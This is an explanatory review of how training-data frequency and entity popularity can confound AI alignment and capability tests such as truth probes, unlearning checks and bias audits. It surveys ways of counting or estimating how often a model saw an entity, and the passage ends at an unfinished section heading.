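# Entity popularity as a hidden confound in alignment measurements

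## How training frequency can distort a test result

Alignment measurements test whether an AI language model behaves as its developers intend. A test may check whether the model's answers are honest, whether it has lost a piece of private or dangerous information that its developers tried to remove, or whether it treats two job applicants differently because of their names. Many of these tests consist of questions about entities, which are named things such as people, places, organizations, books, and products.

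A model's training text may mention one country hundreds of millions of times and one village schoolteacher twice. That difference affects how well the model answers questions about each one, and it can also affect how the model processes the name internally. A score labeled "honesty" or "forgetting" can therefore mostly measure how popular the tested entities are.

### The corpus and its long tail

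A language model starts as a network with arbitrary numerical settings, called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. Later training turns the model into an assistant, but most of its knowledge of the world comes from pretraining. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, trained the two models in its V4 series on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens.

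Few developers publish their corpora, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute's staff built one from a pool of more than nine trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. They used software to remove near-duplicates and sort the web pages by topic and quality. They then trained many small models on different blends of the sources, used the results to predict the best blend, and drew a corpus of about six trillion tokens to match. *SwaFlow* (2026), a later project that reused this corpus, reports that 76% of it is web pages, 14% is scientific PDFs and 7% is code, and that English Wikipedia supplies 0.04%.

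The corpus is a filtered and reweighted sample of what people have written. In one example of their sampling scheme, Ettinger and colleagues drop the worst 40% of pages on a topic and include the best 5% seven times each. The mix they chose also leans heavily towards science and software. These choices presumably make a chemist with a few good web pages appear more often in the training data than in an unfiltered sample, and a local footballer less often.

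Training frequency is the number of times the pretraining corpus mentions an entity. Popularity is the attention the entity gets in the world, usually measured by Wikipedia page views. Researchers often use popularity as a stand-in for training frequency when they cannot see the corpus. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) distinguishes the two and calls training frequency "exposure".

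Mentions are spread very unevenly across entities. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often country names appear in the training corpus of OLMo-2, an earlier model from the same institute, counting variants such as "U.S.A." and "United States" together. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Even Luxembourg is mentioned far more often than most entities. Across all 215 countries and territories counted, a few names account for a large share of the mentions and most appear far less often. This distribution is called Zipfian, and the many rarely mentioned entities are its long tail. Mozafari and colleagues found a long tail in each of the five kinds of entity they sampled: people, locations, organizations, works of art and products.

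People write more about some things than others partly because those things are larger or more consequential. Chan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between a country's area and its number of mentions, with both on logarithmic scales. Being well known also leads to more mentions. For example, a writer who wants to convey the size of an unfamiliar place might compare it to France, which adds another mention of France.

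### Why repetition helps a model learn

After each batch of training text, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the text becomes slightly more probable. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training text of a partly trained model, so that it could not have seen the facts before. They then tracked the probability the model gave to the right completion. The probability jumped after each encounter, then fell as training moved on to other text, quickly at first and more slowly later.

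Whether a model learns a fact then depends on how closely its mentions are spaced. Gains accumulate only if each mention arrives before the last gain has faded, and eventually they make the right answer probable enough for the model to produce it. Chang and colleagues call the longest spacing that allows this the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extrapolating the forgetting curves, and they offer it as a hypothesis about why models do badly on long-tail facts. If they are right, longer training on the same mix of text does not help with a fact whose mentions are spaced beyond the threshold, because the spacing stays the same. Verbatim copies of a passage produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, so the number of mentions is only a rough guide to how firmly a model holds a fact.

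Training on frequent material seems to cause much of the forgetting of rare material. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) mixed rare tasks into training and found that, in small models, updates from common tasks undid what the model had just learned from a rare one. Larger models have room to master the common tasks, which then produce only weak updates, so traces of the rare task survive until it next appears. The rare tasks were artificial, such as learning an arbitrary ordering of tokens, and the largest model had four billion parameters, so extending the result to facts about people and places is an inference, though a natural one. If it holds, test designers can't rely on a fixed number of mentions to separate "known" from "unknown" entities, because an entity that is obscure to a small model may be familiar to a large one trained on the same text.

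A model that has failed to learn a fact usually gives an answer anyway. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how training encourages this. For a rare fact, a generic and plausible continuation often gives a lower loss, on average, than an attempt at the true answer. Asked for the birthplace of a little-known American, a model can do reasonably well by naming a large American city. Such guesses are occasionally right but mostly wrong, and they read just like the answers about famous people.

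### One cause, two effects

A confound is a third variable that affects both of the variables a researcher is comparing, and so creates a misleading link between them. For example, ice-cream sales and burglaries rise and fall together over the year because warm weather increases both, not because one causes the other.

Training frequency can play the part of the weather. As a diagram in words:

*the model's internal response to a name* ← **training frequency** → *the chance that its answer is correct*

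The last few paragraphs cover the right-hand arrow, and this one covers the left-hand arrow. A model turns a name into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of calculation. A name that training has linked to thousands of other words can produce a different pattern of activations from one that rarely appeared in training. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models and training text built for studying entity mentions, cites growing evidence that whole entity names, more than the individual tokens in them, are central to how models acquire knowledge.

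The two outer items in the diagram will be correlated even though no arrow joins them. A researcher looking for a signal inside the model that tracks correct answers may instead find one that tracks familiar names.

Researchers usually look inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations to detect some property. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method for detecting false answers. Researchers collect a model's responses, label each one correct or incorrect, and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. The classifier will use whatever separates the two groups, whether or not it has to do with truth. If one group is full of responses about celebrities, the classifier can predict the label by detecting fame.

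### A worked example

Suppose a researcher asks a model one question about each of 1,000 entities, half popular and half obscure.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 popular entities | 400 | 100 | 1 |
| 500 obscure entities | 100 | 400 | 0 |

The researcher's "truth detector" is supposed to give higher scores to correct answers, but it responds only to the entity's popularity. It gives 1 to every answer about a popular entity and 0 to every other answer.

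Researchers usually grade such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0.

Here 400 of the 500 correct answers concern popular entities, so a randomly chosen correct answer has a 0.8 chance of scoring 1. Only 100 of the 500 wrong answers do, a chance of 0.2. The possible pairs divide up as follows:

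- The correct answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The detector has the order right.
- Both answers score the same: 0.8 × 0.2 for two popular entities plus 0.2 × 0.8 for two obscure ones, which makes 0.32. These are ties.
- The correct answer scores 0 and the wrong one 1: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The detector has the order backwards.

The AUROC is 0.64 plus half of 0.32, which is 0.80. If published as it stands, this result would look like decent evidence that something inside the model tracks truth.

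Among the popular entities alone, the detector gives all 500 answers a score of 1, including 400 correct ones and 100 wrong ones. Every pair of a correct and a wrong answer is therefore tied, and the AUROC is 0.50. The AUROC for the obscure entities is also 0.50, so the detector performs at chance within each group.

In this second calculation, a stratified analysis, the researcher splits the test items into groups of similar frequency and reports the result within each group. Medical researchers grade diagnostic markers by the same measure and have long had the same worry. *Web-Based Genome-Wide Association Study Identifies Two Novel Loci*, a study of Parkinson's disease, adjusts its figures for ancestry and other background variables so that the accuracy it reports comes from genetic effects.

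The pooled figure is more misleading when the gap in accuracy between the groups is larger. If the model had answered 60% of the popular questions and 40% of the obscure ones correctly, the same detector would have scored 0.60. If accuracy had been equal in both groups, it would have scored 0.50, no better than chance. The distortion appears only when both arrows in the diagram are present.

The pooled figure can also rank detectors in the wrong order. A rival detector that ignores popularity but has some ability to tell true from false might order 70% of pairs correctly, whichever groups they come from. Its AUROC would be 0.70 both pooled and within each group, so on the pooled set it would rank below the detector that uses only popularity, which scores 0.80. If someone combined the two, sorting by popularity first and using the rival to break ties, the pooled AUROC would be 0.64 + 0.32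 × 0.70, or about 0.86, so the rival's information about truth would raise the pooled figure only from 0.80 to 0.86.

The 0.80 was calculated correctly. The popularity detector would give reasonably useful warnings to a user whose questions had this same mix of famous and obscure subjects, but it would stop giving them if the user asked only about famous people. The mistake is to call it a truth detector and expect it to work on a different mix.

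Stratifying leaves some of the confound in place if the groups are too broad. A group that held both France and Luxembourg would still contain a thirtyfold difference in training frequency. But narrower groups contain less data. The popular half of the example has only 100 wrong answers, so if the researcher cut it into ten slices, each would have about ten, and a single odd item could noticeably change the result. Sometimes frequency is also part of what a test is meant to measure, and then removing it is an error.

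### The same distortion in other tests

Training frequency can also distort tests that don't use a probe. In an unlearning test, which checks whether a modified model has lost particular knowledge, a removal method can look thorough because the facts chosen for removal were obscure and the model had barely learned them. A memorization score, meant to show that a model has stored a particular document, can rise because the document is about a famous person whose details the model could have learned from thousands of other pages. A bias audit that swaps the names on otherwise identical job applications can record a reaction to rare names as a reaction to an ethnic group, if that group's names are also rarer in the corpus. On a capability test that asks which of two countries is larger, a model can score well by naming the one it has seen more often, since large countries tend to be mentioned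 more.

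## Counting and estimating how often a model saw an entity

To check for any of these distortions, a researcher needs to know how often the model saw each test entity during pretraining. The most direct method is to count the entity's mentions in the pretraining corpus. Without the corpus, the researcher has to estimate that number from a proxy. Some proxies come from outside the model, such as Wikipedia page views, and others come from the model's own activations or answers.

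### Counting strings in trillions of tokens

Searching several trillion tokens for every name on a test would take far too long. One alternative is to build a table of phrase counts in advance, but its size grows rapidly with phrase length. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a table of all the five-token phrases in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would fill 28 terabytes, and many book titles are longer than that. The paper's tool, infini-gram, instead uses a suffix array, which can count phrases of any length.

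A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of a text. The word "banana" has six of them, which in alphabetical order are:

*a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*

Each occurrence of "an" in "banana" begins a suffix that starts with "an", and alphabetical order puts those suffixes next to each other. They are second and third in the list, so "an" occurs twice. To count any string, a computer only has to find the first and last suffixes that start with it. It can find each one the way people look up a word in a paper dictionary, by opening the list in the middle, checking whether the target comes earlier or later, and repeating this with the half that contains it. Each search through a trillion suffixes takes about 40 steps.

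Infini-gram treats a corpus in the same way, with tokens in place of letters. It stores only the starting position of each suffix, so the text and its index together take seven bytes per token. Liu and colleagues indexed the 1.4-trillion-token corpus in about two days on one machine, and the tool then returned a count in under 20 milliseconds on average, regardless of phrase length. Counts from separate indexes can be added, so a team can split a large corpus into pieces. Mozafari and colleagues indexed 7.4 trillion tokens, the full training text of two recent Olmo models, in 128 pieces. This took a week on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and about 100 terabytes of disk. A job that size is feasible for a university computing center but not for most people who want to test a model.

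*Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often diagnoses appear near symptoms, describes several limits of counting with Infini-gram. The tool matches tokens, and the same word becomes different tokens depending on whether it has a capital letter and whether a space comes before it, so the researchers had to search for each term in at least four forms. A single "or" query accepts only four forms, so for terms with more variants they had to split the query and correct for double counting. The tool counts two terms as co-occurring only if they fall within 1,000 tokens of each other. When either term appears more than 500,000 times, the co-occurrence count is an estimate, so researchers can't get exact co-occurrence counts for the most famous entities, such as China.

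The choice of window doesn't seem to matter much. What's In My Big Data, another search tool for open corpora, counts two terms as co-occurring if they appear anywhere in the same document. Models aren't always trained on whole documents, because developers cut long ones into sequences of fixed length. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, wrote a program that counts pairs within the exact sequences used to train OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Their exact counts, plotted against the document-level counts, fell along a line with a slope of 0.94, so the document-level counts were only slightly too high. The program can also count how many times a pair had appeared in the training data by a given point in training, which a total for the whole corpus can't show. It searched about two trillion tokens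 for some 10,000 terms in about a day on 900 processors.

### From strings to entities

A string count can be too low, because writers refer to the same thing in many ways. Jia and colleagues found no passages that contained both "throbbing headache" and "hypertensive emergency". When they added three synonyms, such as "pounding headache", they found enough passages to move that diagnosis from fourth to first in their ranking for one exam question. They also found that some phrases, such as "burnt rubber smell", had no standard synonym.

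A string count can also be too high, because different things share a name. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. This error is worst for rare entities. A few thousand stray matches barely change the count for France, but they would make up most of the count for a village schoolteacher who shares a name with a senator.

Adding aliases to the search reduces the first error and increases the second. For example, if the search ignores capitals, the alias "US" for the United States also matches every "us" in the corpus. To address this, Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, check each entity's aliases and remove those that could refer to something else.

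The more thorough solution is entity linking, in which software reads each mention in context and assigns it to a specific entity. *LMEnt* applies it to the whole of English Wikipedia, 3.6 billion tokens, using three sources:

- Hyperlinks, which Wikipedia's editors have already attached to many names.
- An entity-linking model, which reads the words around an unlinked name and picks the best match from a set of descriptions.
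- A coreference model, which works out what phrases such as "the team" and "his" refer to.

In the article on the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, these sources together link one "Buffalo" to his team, the Buffalo Bills, another to the city, and "the team" to the Bills. They yield about 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities, each with its identifier in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database.

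*LMEnt* also compares entity linking with string search on 1,000 entities, using a Gemini model to judge whether each retrieved passage mentioned the right entity. Entity linking found more correct passages for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. More than 97% of the passages it retrieved were correct, even when it retrieved very many. That share fell to 84% for a search on the exact name and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases, and adding aliases made string search worse overall.

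Entity linking is slow. Annotating Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end GPUs. At that rate, a corpus of six trillion tokens would take the same GPUs about 23 years, and most of its text would lack the hyperlinks that Wikipedia's editors add, which help identify entities. This is presumably why researchers who work with full corpora still count strings.

The most accurate count of an entity may not always be the right one to use. If a probe might be reacting to familiar names, a string count that includes every namesake may be closer to what the model responds to. A model may also learn less from pronouns than from names. *LMEnt* finds that, among facts whose two entities co-occur more than 1,000 times, passages that name both entities outright make up a larger share for the facts the model gets right than for those it gets wrong.

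For a test of facts, it is better to count the passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer. *LMEnt* reports that a model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, tracks this count more closely than it tracks page views or the number of passages that mention either the subject or the answer. Counting only the entity misses cases where the entity is famous but the fact is obscure.

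### Page views and other outside proxies

Wikipedia page views are free, cover almost every entity anyone would ask about, and don't depend on any particular model. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses them for these reasons, as a single popularity measure for 22 models with different training data. Wikipedia had a page for 99.3% of the correct answers in its questions. The views should come from the period the corpus covers. Mozafari and colleagues used views from July 2015 to December 2024, choosing that end date because the corpus ends then. They give Greenland as an example of an entity whose popularity can jump after a model's training data ends.

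A deeper problem is that page views measure how much people read about an entity, while a corpus consists of what people wrote. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and recorded what share of the models recognized each. Total page views in the first year explained 39% of the variation between events. Views on the busiest day alone explained 34%, and how long attention lasted added less than five percentage points. They attribute this to people writing most of the text about an event at its peak, while readers who look it up months later add hardly any. They also note that page views track recognition closely for celebrities but much less well for technical subjects, where a software library whose page has few visitors may appear throughout the corpus.

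Other proxies measure how much information people have recorded about an entity. For *KGHaluBench*, a test of factual accuracy, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined seven: page views, site links, links to other entities in Wikidata, identifiers in outside databases, the length of the Wikipedia page, the number of Wikidata statements and the number of references supporting those statements. They ran 34 models on 51,000 questions and used most of the results to weight the proxies. They then combined the resulting popularity score with an estimate of how hard each kind of fact is to recall. On the remaining questions, this combined difficulty estimate had a correlation of only −0.40 with the models' scores.

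That is not much for a formula fitted to the same models' results. Part of the reason may be that scores on single questions are noisy, since each question was worth at most three points. Robertson and colleagues didn't compare any of the seven with corpus counts or publish the weight of each, so their result doesn't show whether site links or statement counts are better proxies than page views.

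### How well page views match the counts

Mozafari and colleagues did make the comparison with corpus counts. For each of five entity types, they drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata and counted how often each one appeared in the 7.4 trillion tokens. They kept the 200 least frequent and 200 most frequent entities of each type, for a total of 2,000.

They then compared the counts with page views and with two kinds of judgment from the seven-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on that corpus. In the first, the model rated an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000. In the second, it chose the more popular of two entities. The researchers converted these choices into a single ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula similar to the one used for chess ratings. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the corpus counts across the five types. A Spearman correlation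 measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

| | All 400 per type | 200 rarest | 200 most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Ratings, smaller model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Ratings, larger model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise choices, smaller model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Pairwise choices, larger model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

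The match between page views and counts varies by entity type. It ranges from 0.688 for products to 0.826 for locations over all 400 entities. It is essentially zero among the rarest people and locations. Among the most common entities, it is 0.701 for locations but only 0.160 for works of art.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that page views generally match training frequency well but are unreliable for rare entities. Their sample makes both conclusions look stronger than they are.

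The overall figure is high partly because the sample leaves out entities of medium popularity. If page views separated the popular group from the rare group perfectly but ranked the entities within each group at random, the rank correlation would still be about 0.75. With *n* entities, the ranks have a variance of about *n*²/12. The average rank in each group lies *n*/4 from the midpoint, so the two rankings have a covariance of about *n*²/16, and dividing the covariance by the variance gives 0.75. A proxy that only separated famous entities from obscure ones would therefore do about as well as page views did.

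The figures within the groups are low partly for the opposite reason. When all the items in a sample have similar counts, small errors in the proxy are enough to scramble their order. Statisticians have a formula for how selection changes an ordinary correlation *r*:

*r′* = *rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²)

Here *k* is the spread of the counts in the selected sample divided by their spread in the full sample. Suppose page views and counts, both on logarithmic scales, followed a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.5 across all 5,000 entities. Keeping only the top and bottom 4%, as this study did, would make *k* about 2.2 and raise the correlation to 0.78. Within either group alone, *k* would be about 0.36 and the correlation would fall to 0.20.

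So a single, moderate relationship could produce something close to the whole top row of the table. The calculation is rough, because real counts aren't bell-shaped and Spearman correlations behave a little differently. The two groups probably differ because of the long tail. The most common entities still span a huge range of counts, while the rarest may all have only a handful of mentions. The researchers kept just 400 entities per type because asking the models about every pair among 5,000 would have taken about 750 million prompts. Page views need no prompts, so anyone with the counts could easily compute the correlation between the two for all 25,000 entities.

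The narrow range can't explain everything, though. The models' pairwise choices reached 0.28 to 0.31 on the same rare entities, and they did better than page views in all five types for both models. With 200 entities per type, chance would typically move the five-type average by only about 0.03. The rare entities must therefore differ in frequency, and page views mostly don't reflect those differences.

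The counts may be misleading because they count strings, not entities. An obscure product named after an everyday word would have a high count, and the model might also treat the name as familiar. The count and the model's familiarity would then agree, but both would reflect the word rather than the product. Among rare entities, products do have the highest correlations (0.54 for the smaller model and 0.48 for the larger), which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

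The paper's main claim, that models' judgments of popularity follow training frequency more closely than they follow page views, needs more support. The paper reports how well the judgments correlate with corpus counts but not with page views, so readers can't compare the two.

### Estimating frequency from the model's internals

If training frequency leaves traces in a model, it should be possible to work backwards from the traces. Merullo and colleagues tried this with the way models recall facts. Take the phrase "Miles Davis plays the", which a model completes with "trumpet". Let **s** be the activations that represent Miles Davis in a middle layer, and **o** the final-layer activations that yield "trumpet". For some kinds of fact, one simple formula gives nearly the same **o** as all the layers in between, whatever the subject:

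**o** ≈ *W***s** + *b*

Here *W* is a fixed grid of numbers and *b* is a fixed list of numbers. The researchers estimated both from eight examples of each kind of fact, by measuring how **o** responds to small changes in **s**. They then tested whether the formula gave the same answers as the model, and whether they could use it to alter **s** to make the model give a different answer, such as "guitar".

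The formula works best for kinds of fact whose subjects and answers often appear together. Average co-occurrence had a 0.82 correlation with success on the second test. The formula became almost perfectly reliable above roughly 1,000 co-occurrences in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, 2,000 in GPT-J (an older open model with six billion parameters), and 4,000 in a smaller OLMo model.

Merullo and colleagues then trained a regression model that used how well the formula worked for facts about an answer, such as "The Beatles", to predict how often that answer occurs in the corpus. A prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. To simulate a secret corpus, they fitted the regression on one model and applied it to another with different training data.

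| Share of predictions within a factor of ten | Fitted on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Measures from the linear formula | 65% | 49% |
| The model's confidence and accuracy only | 42% | 41% |
| Always guessing the average | 31% | 41% |

The method clearly has some predictive power, at least in one direction, but a third to a half of its predictions are too high or too low by more than a factor of ten. The regression predicted about 975,000 mentions of the constellation Boötes, but there were only 2,817. It estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's. The true number was 27,094. Predictions of how often two entities occur together were barely better than guessing the average. A researcher could use the method to compare large groups of entities, but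 shouldn't trust it for any single entity.

A much simpler measure is the probability the model gives to the name itself. Abdallah and colleagues computed it for the entities in their multiple-choice questions. For a name *e* made up of *L* tokens, it is the average log-probability of each token given the ones before:

Fam(*e*) = (1/*L*) Σ log *P*(token | earlier tokens)

The measure's Spearman correlation with page views averaged 0.70 across the 22 models and was higher in larger ones. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, for example, it rose from 0.51 at half a billion parameters to 0.85 at 32 billion. The measure was compared only with page views, so the correlation shows that two proxies agree but not how well either tracks the corpus. An obvious weakness of the measure is that a band named after a common phrase gets a high probability even if nobody has heard of the band.

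### Asking the model

Researchers can question any model, including one whose parameters are secret. Li and Shi used this to build a score called NameRank. They ask 36 models about a person or thing, giving only a little context, such as a job and a field. Another model judges each reply and gives credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed from the question. The score is the share of the 36 models that earn credit. Perplexity, an AI search company, scores 0.89, while its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, scores 0.75 and another co-founder, Johnny Ho, scores 0.28.

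Several checks suggest that the score measures something real. Invented people score no more than 0.02. Differences between entities account for 56% of the variation in the judge's verdicts, against 9% for differences between models. But the score measures recognition, and Li and Shi didn't compare it with counts from any corpus. It also can't rank Nobel laureates by fame, because they all score above 0.95, or rank people whom no model recognizes.

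Asking a model to compare two entities gives a finer ranking, as the pairwise choices in the table of correlations with corpus counts show. To find out what such comparisons depend on, Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which entity they knew more about in each of 3,350 pairs. The three models' combined ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with NameRank. But among the entities a model knew, its ranking was almost unrelated to how well it had described them, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.04. The three models' rankings agreed with one another at about 0.90.

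The near-zero figures are partly noise, since each is based on a single graded answer per entity. Still, the models' comparisons seem to reflect how famous an entity is in general, regardless of how well each model can answer questions about it. General fame may be good enough for estimating training frequency, because developers draw heavily on the same web. But pairwise comparisons would be a poor way to discover that one developer's corpus had an unusually large amount of text about, say, Indian cinema.

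Any estimate that comes from the model may be circular. A high NameRank means that models answered a question about the entity correctly. If a researcher uses it to adjust a test of factual accuracy, the adjustment removes part of the accuracy the test was meant to measure. An honesty probe has the same problem when it is adjusted with measures taken from the same activations. Page views and corpus counts don't have this problem.

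### Closed models

Outsiders don't have the training corpus or the parameters of most commercial models, so they can't use the linear formula. They usually can't use token probabilities either, because most closed services don't provide them.

One remaining option is to borrow counts from an open corpus. Jia and colleagues did this for Meta's LLaMA 65B by counting in RedPajama, an open corpus that follows Meta's published recipe. Some evidence suggests that borrowed counts work even without a recipe. *LMEnt* finds that co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia track the accuracy of models trained on far more than Wikipedia. Borrowed counts will be least reliable where developers' choices differ most, for instance on languages or subjects that one developer deliberately includes more of.

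Page views are good enough to compare groups that differ widely in popularity, such as famous and obscure entities, but they are a poor basis for matching one rare entity with another. Borrowed counts of the exact fact are probably better for matching, with the model's pairwise choices as a second check. If the borrowed counts and the page views lead to different conclusions, the result depends on the proxy. Agreement is mildly reassuring, but both could be wrong in the same way, since an imperfect proxy leaves some of the confound in place.

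The best available check is to run the same test on an open model first, adjusting the result once with real counts and once with page views. A large gap between the two adjusted results would be a good reason not to rely on page views for the closed model.

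## Correlations between frequency and scores on capability tests

The simplest way to use counts or page views is to compare them with a model's score on each question. Researchers have done this since 2022 and usually find that accuracy rises with frequency. It is harder to tell how much of a score reflects an ability, such as arithmetic or medical reasoning, and how much reflects familiarity with the particular items on the test.

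### Early results, from 2022

The first studies used models that are weak by current standards, so their methods are now more useful than their numerical results. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested arithmetic, because how often a number appears in print should not affect someone's ability to multiply it. They showed GPT-J and two smaller models a few solved examples, then asked them to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. They also counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the public corpus used to train all three models.

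The frequency gap is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the items minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth. Given two solved examples, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right. Ranking the items by the frequency of the first number gave a gap of 78 points, and ranking them by how often the first number and the right answer appear within five words of each other gave a gap of 90 points. GPT-J got 88% of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points when the items were ranked by the first number's frequency.

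Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier for anyone than multiplying by 87. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and warn that other confounds may remain. Size can't explain everything, since GPT-J's accuracy on 23 and on 24 differed by more than 20 points, but they picked that one pair as an illustration. The gap between common and rare numbers disappeared when the task was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. After 16 examples, GPT-J made no mistakes on any number.

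*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern for trivia questions. The researchers used entity linking to count the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when its corpus contained about ten such documents and more than 55% when it contained ten thousand. The counts were noisy. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question.

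Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at how well human annotators agreed on the answers to one of the question sets. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, so their accuracy shows only that the rare questions were clear and easy to look up, not that the facts were equally easy to remember.

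Kandpal and colleagues found stronger evidence in a retraining experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a public web corpus. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many such documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few.

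So the documents do help cause the right answers, but the experiment is fairly crude. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, including a lot of other text about the same subjects, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. The researchers compared the two models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, so the result includes any general loss of ability in the second model. The experiment also compared all of the documents with none, so it provides little evidence about whether ten thousand mentions teach a model more than one thousand.

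*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a test designed to cover obscure subjects because existing question sets mostly ask about famous ones. It contains 14,000 questions made from 16 kinds of Wikidata facts, and records the Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. Page views correlated with correct answers for nearly every kind of fact. The correlation was about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a six-billion-parameter model got 15% right and GPT-3 got 19%.

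Questions that asked which country something is in were an exception, because accuracy was high and didn't vary with popularity. Mallen and colleagues think that models often guessed the answer from the name, as one might guess that a village with a Polish name is in Poland. If they are right, models could often answer correctly without knowing the place, so the lack of a trend doesn't mean that they knew obscure places as well as famous ones.

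### Popularity and recall in 2026

Popularity still affects what much stronger models produce. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about an entity as short factual statements. They sampled 200 entities from each of three popularity bands, using the number of Wikidata statements about an entity as a proxy for its popularity. They compared each list with facts and passages from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the passages support, and recall is the share of the reference facts that the list covers.

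| | Under 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

GPT-5.4 covers 60% more of the reference facts for the most popular entities than for the least popular, while its precision barely changes. DeepSeek V3.2's recall and precision both rise with popularity, mostly between the middle and top bands. Meta's Llama 4 Scout shows no clear trend, though its recall is so low in every band that it has little room to vary.

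Part of the rise in recall may come from the prompt, which gave 50 or 100 facts as possible lengths for a list about a very popular subject but only 5 or 10 for a less popular one. A model that followed this guidance would cover more facts about famous subjects even if its knowledge of all subjects were equally good. The effect could be large, because when Giordano and Razniewski varied the suggested numbers in a separate experiment, GPT-5.4's recall moved between 21% and 27%, a range nearly half as large as the difference between its top and bottom bands.

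The precision probably stays steady because GPT-5.4 sometimes gives no answer. In another experiment, it returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, and for no more than 16 of 100 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made it less likely to discuss people. When they asked about 100 things that don't exist, GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. A cautious model can keep its precision steady by making fewer claims about subjects it has learned less about, so a test that graded only its claims would find almost no effect of popularity.

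Even the entities in the bottom band aren't very obscure, because every entity on the test has a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata.

### What a correlation leaves open

Accuracy may rise with frequency for several reasons. The model may have learned the facts through repetition. The frequent items may be easier for some other reason, as small numbers are in arithmetic. Or the model may be choosing the most familiar answer, which works well on a test where that answer is usually right. A correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for what the model would do on another test.

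A missing correlation is just as ambiguous. The model may have learned a general rule, as GPT-J did with decades, or it may be able to guess the answers, as with PopQA's countries, or it may do badly on everything.

To get further, researchers have to change the test or find something to compare the model with.

### Scoring a test with counts alone

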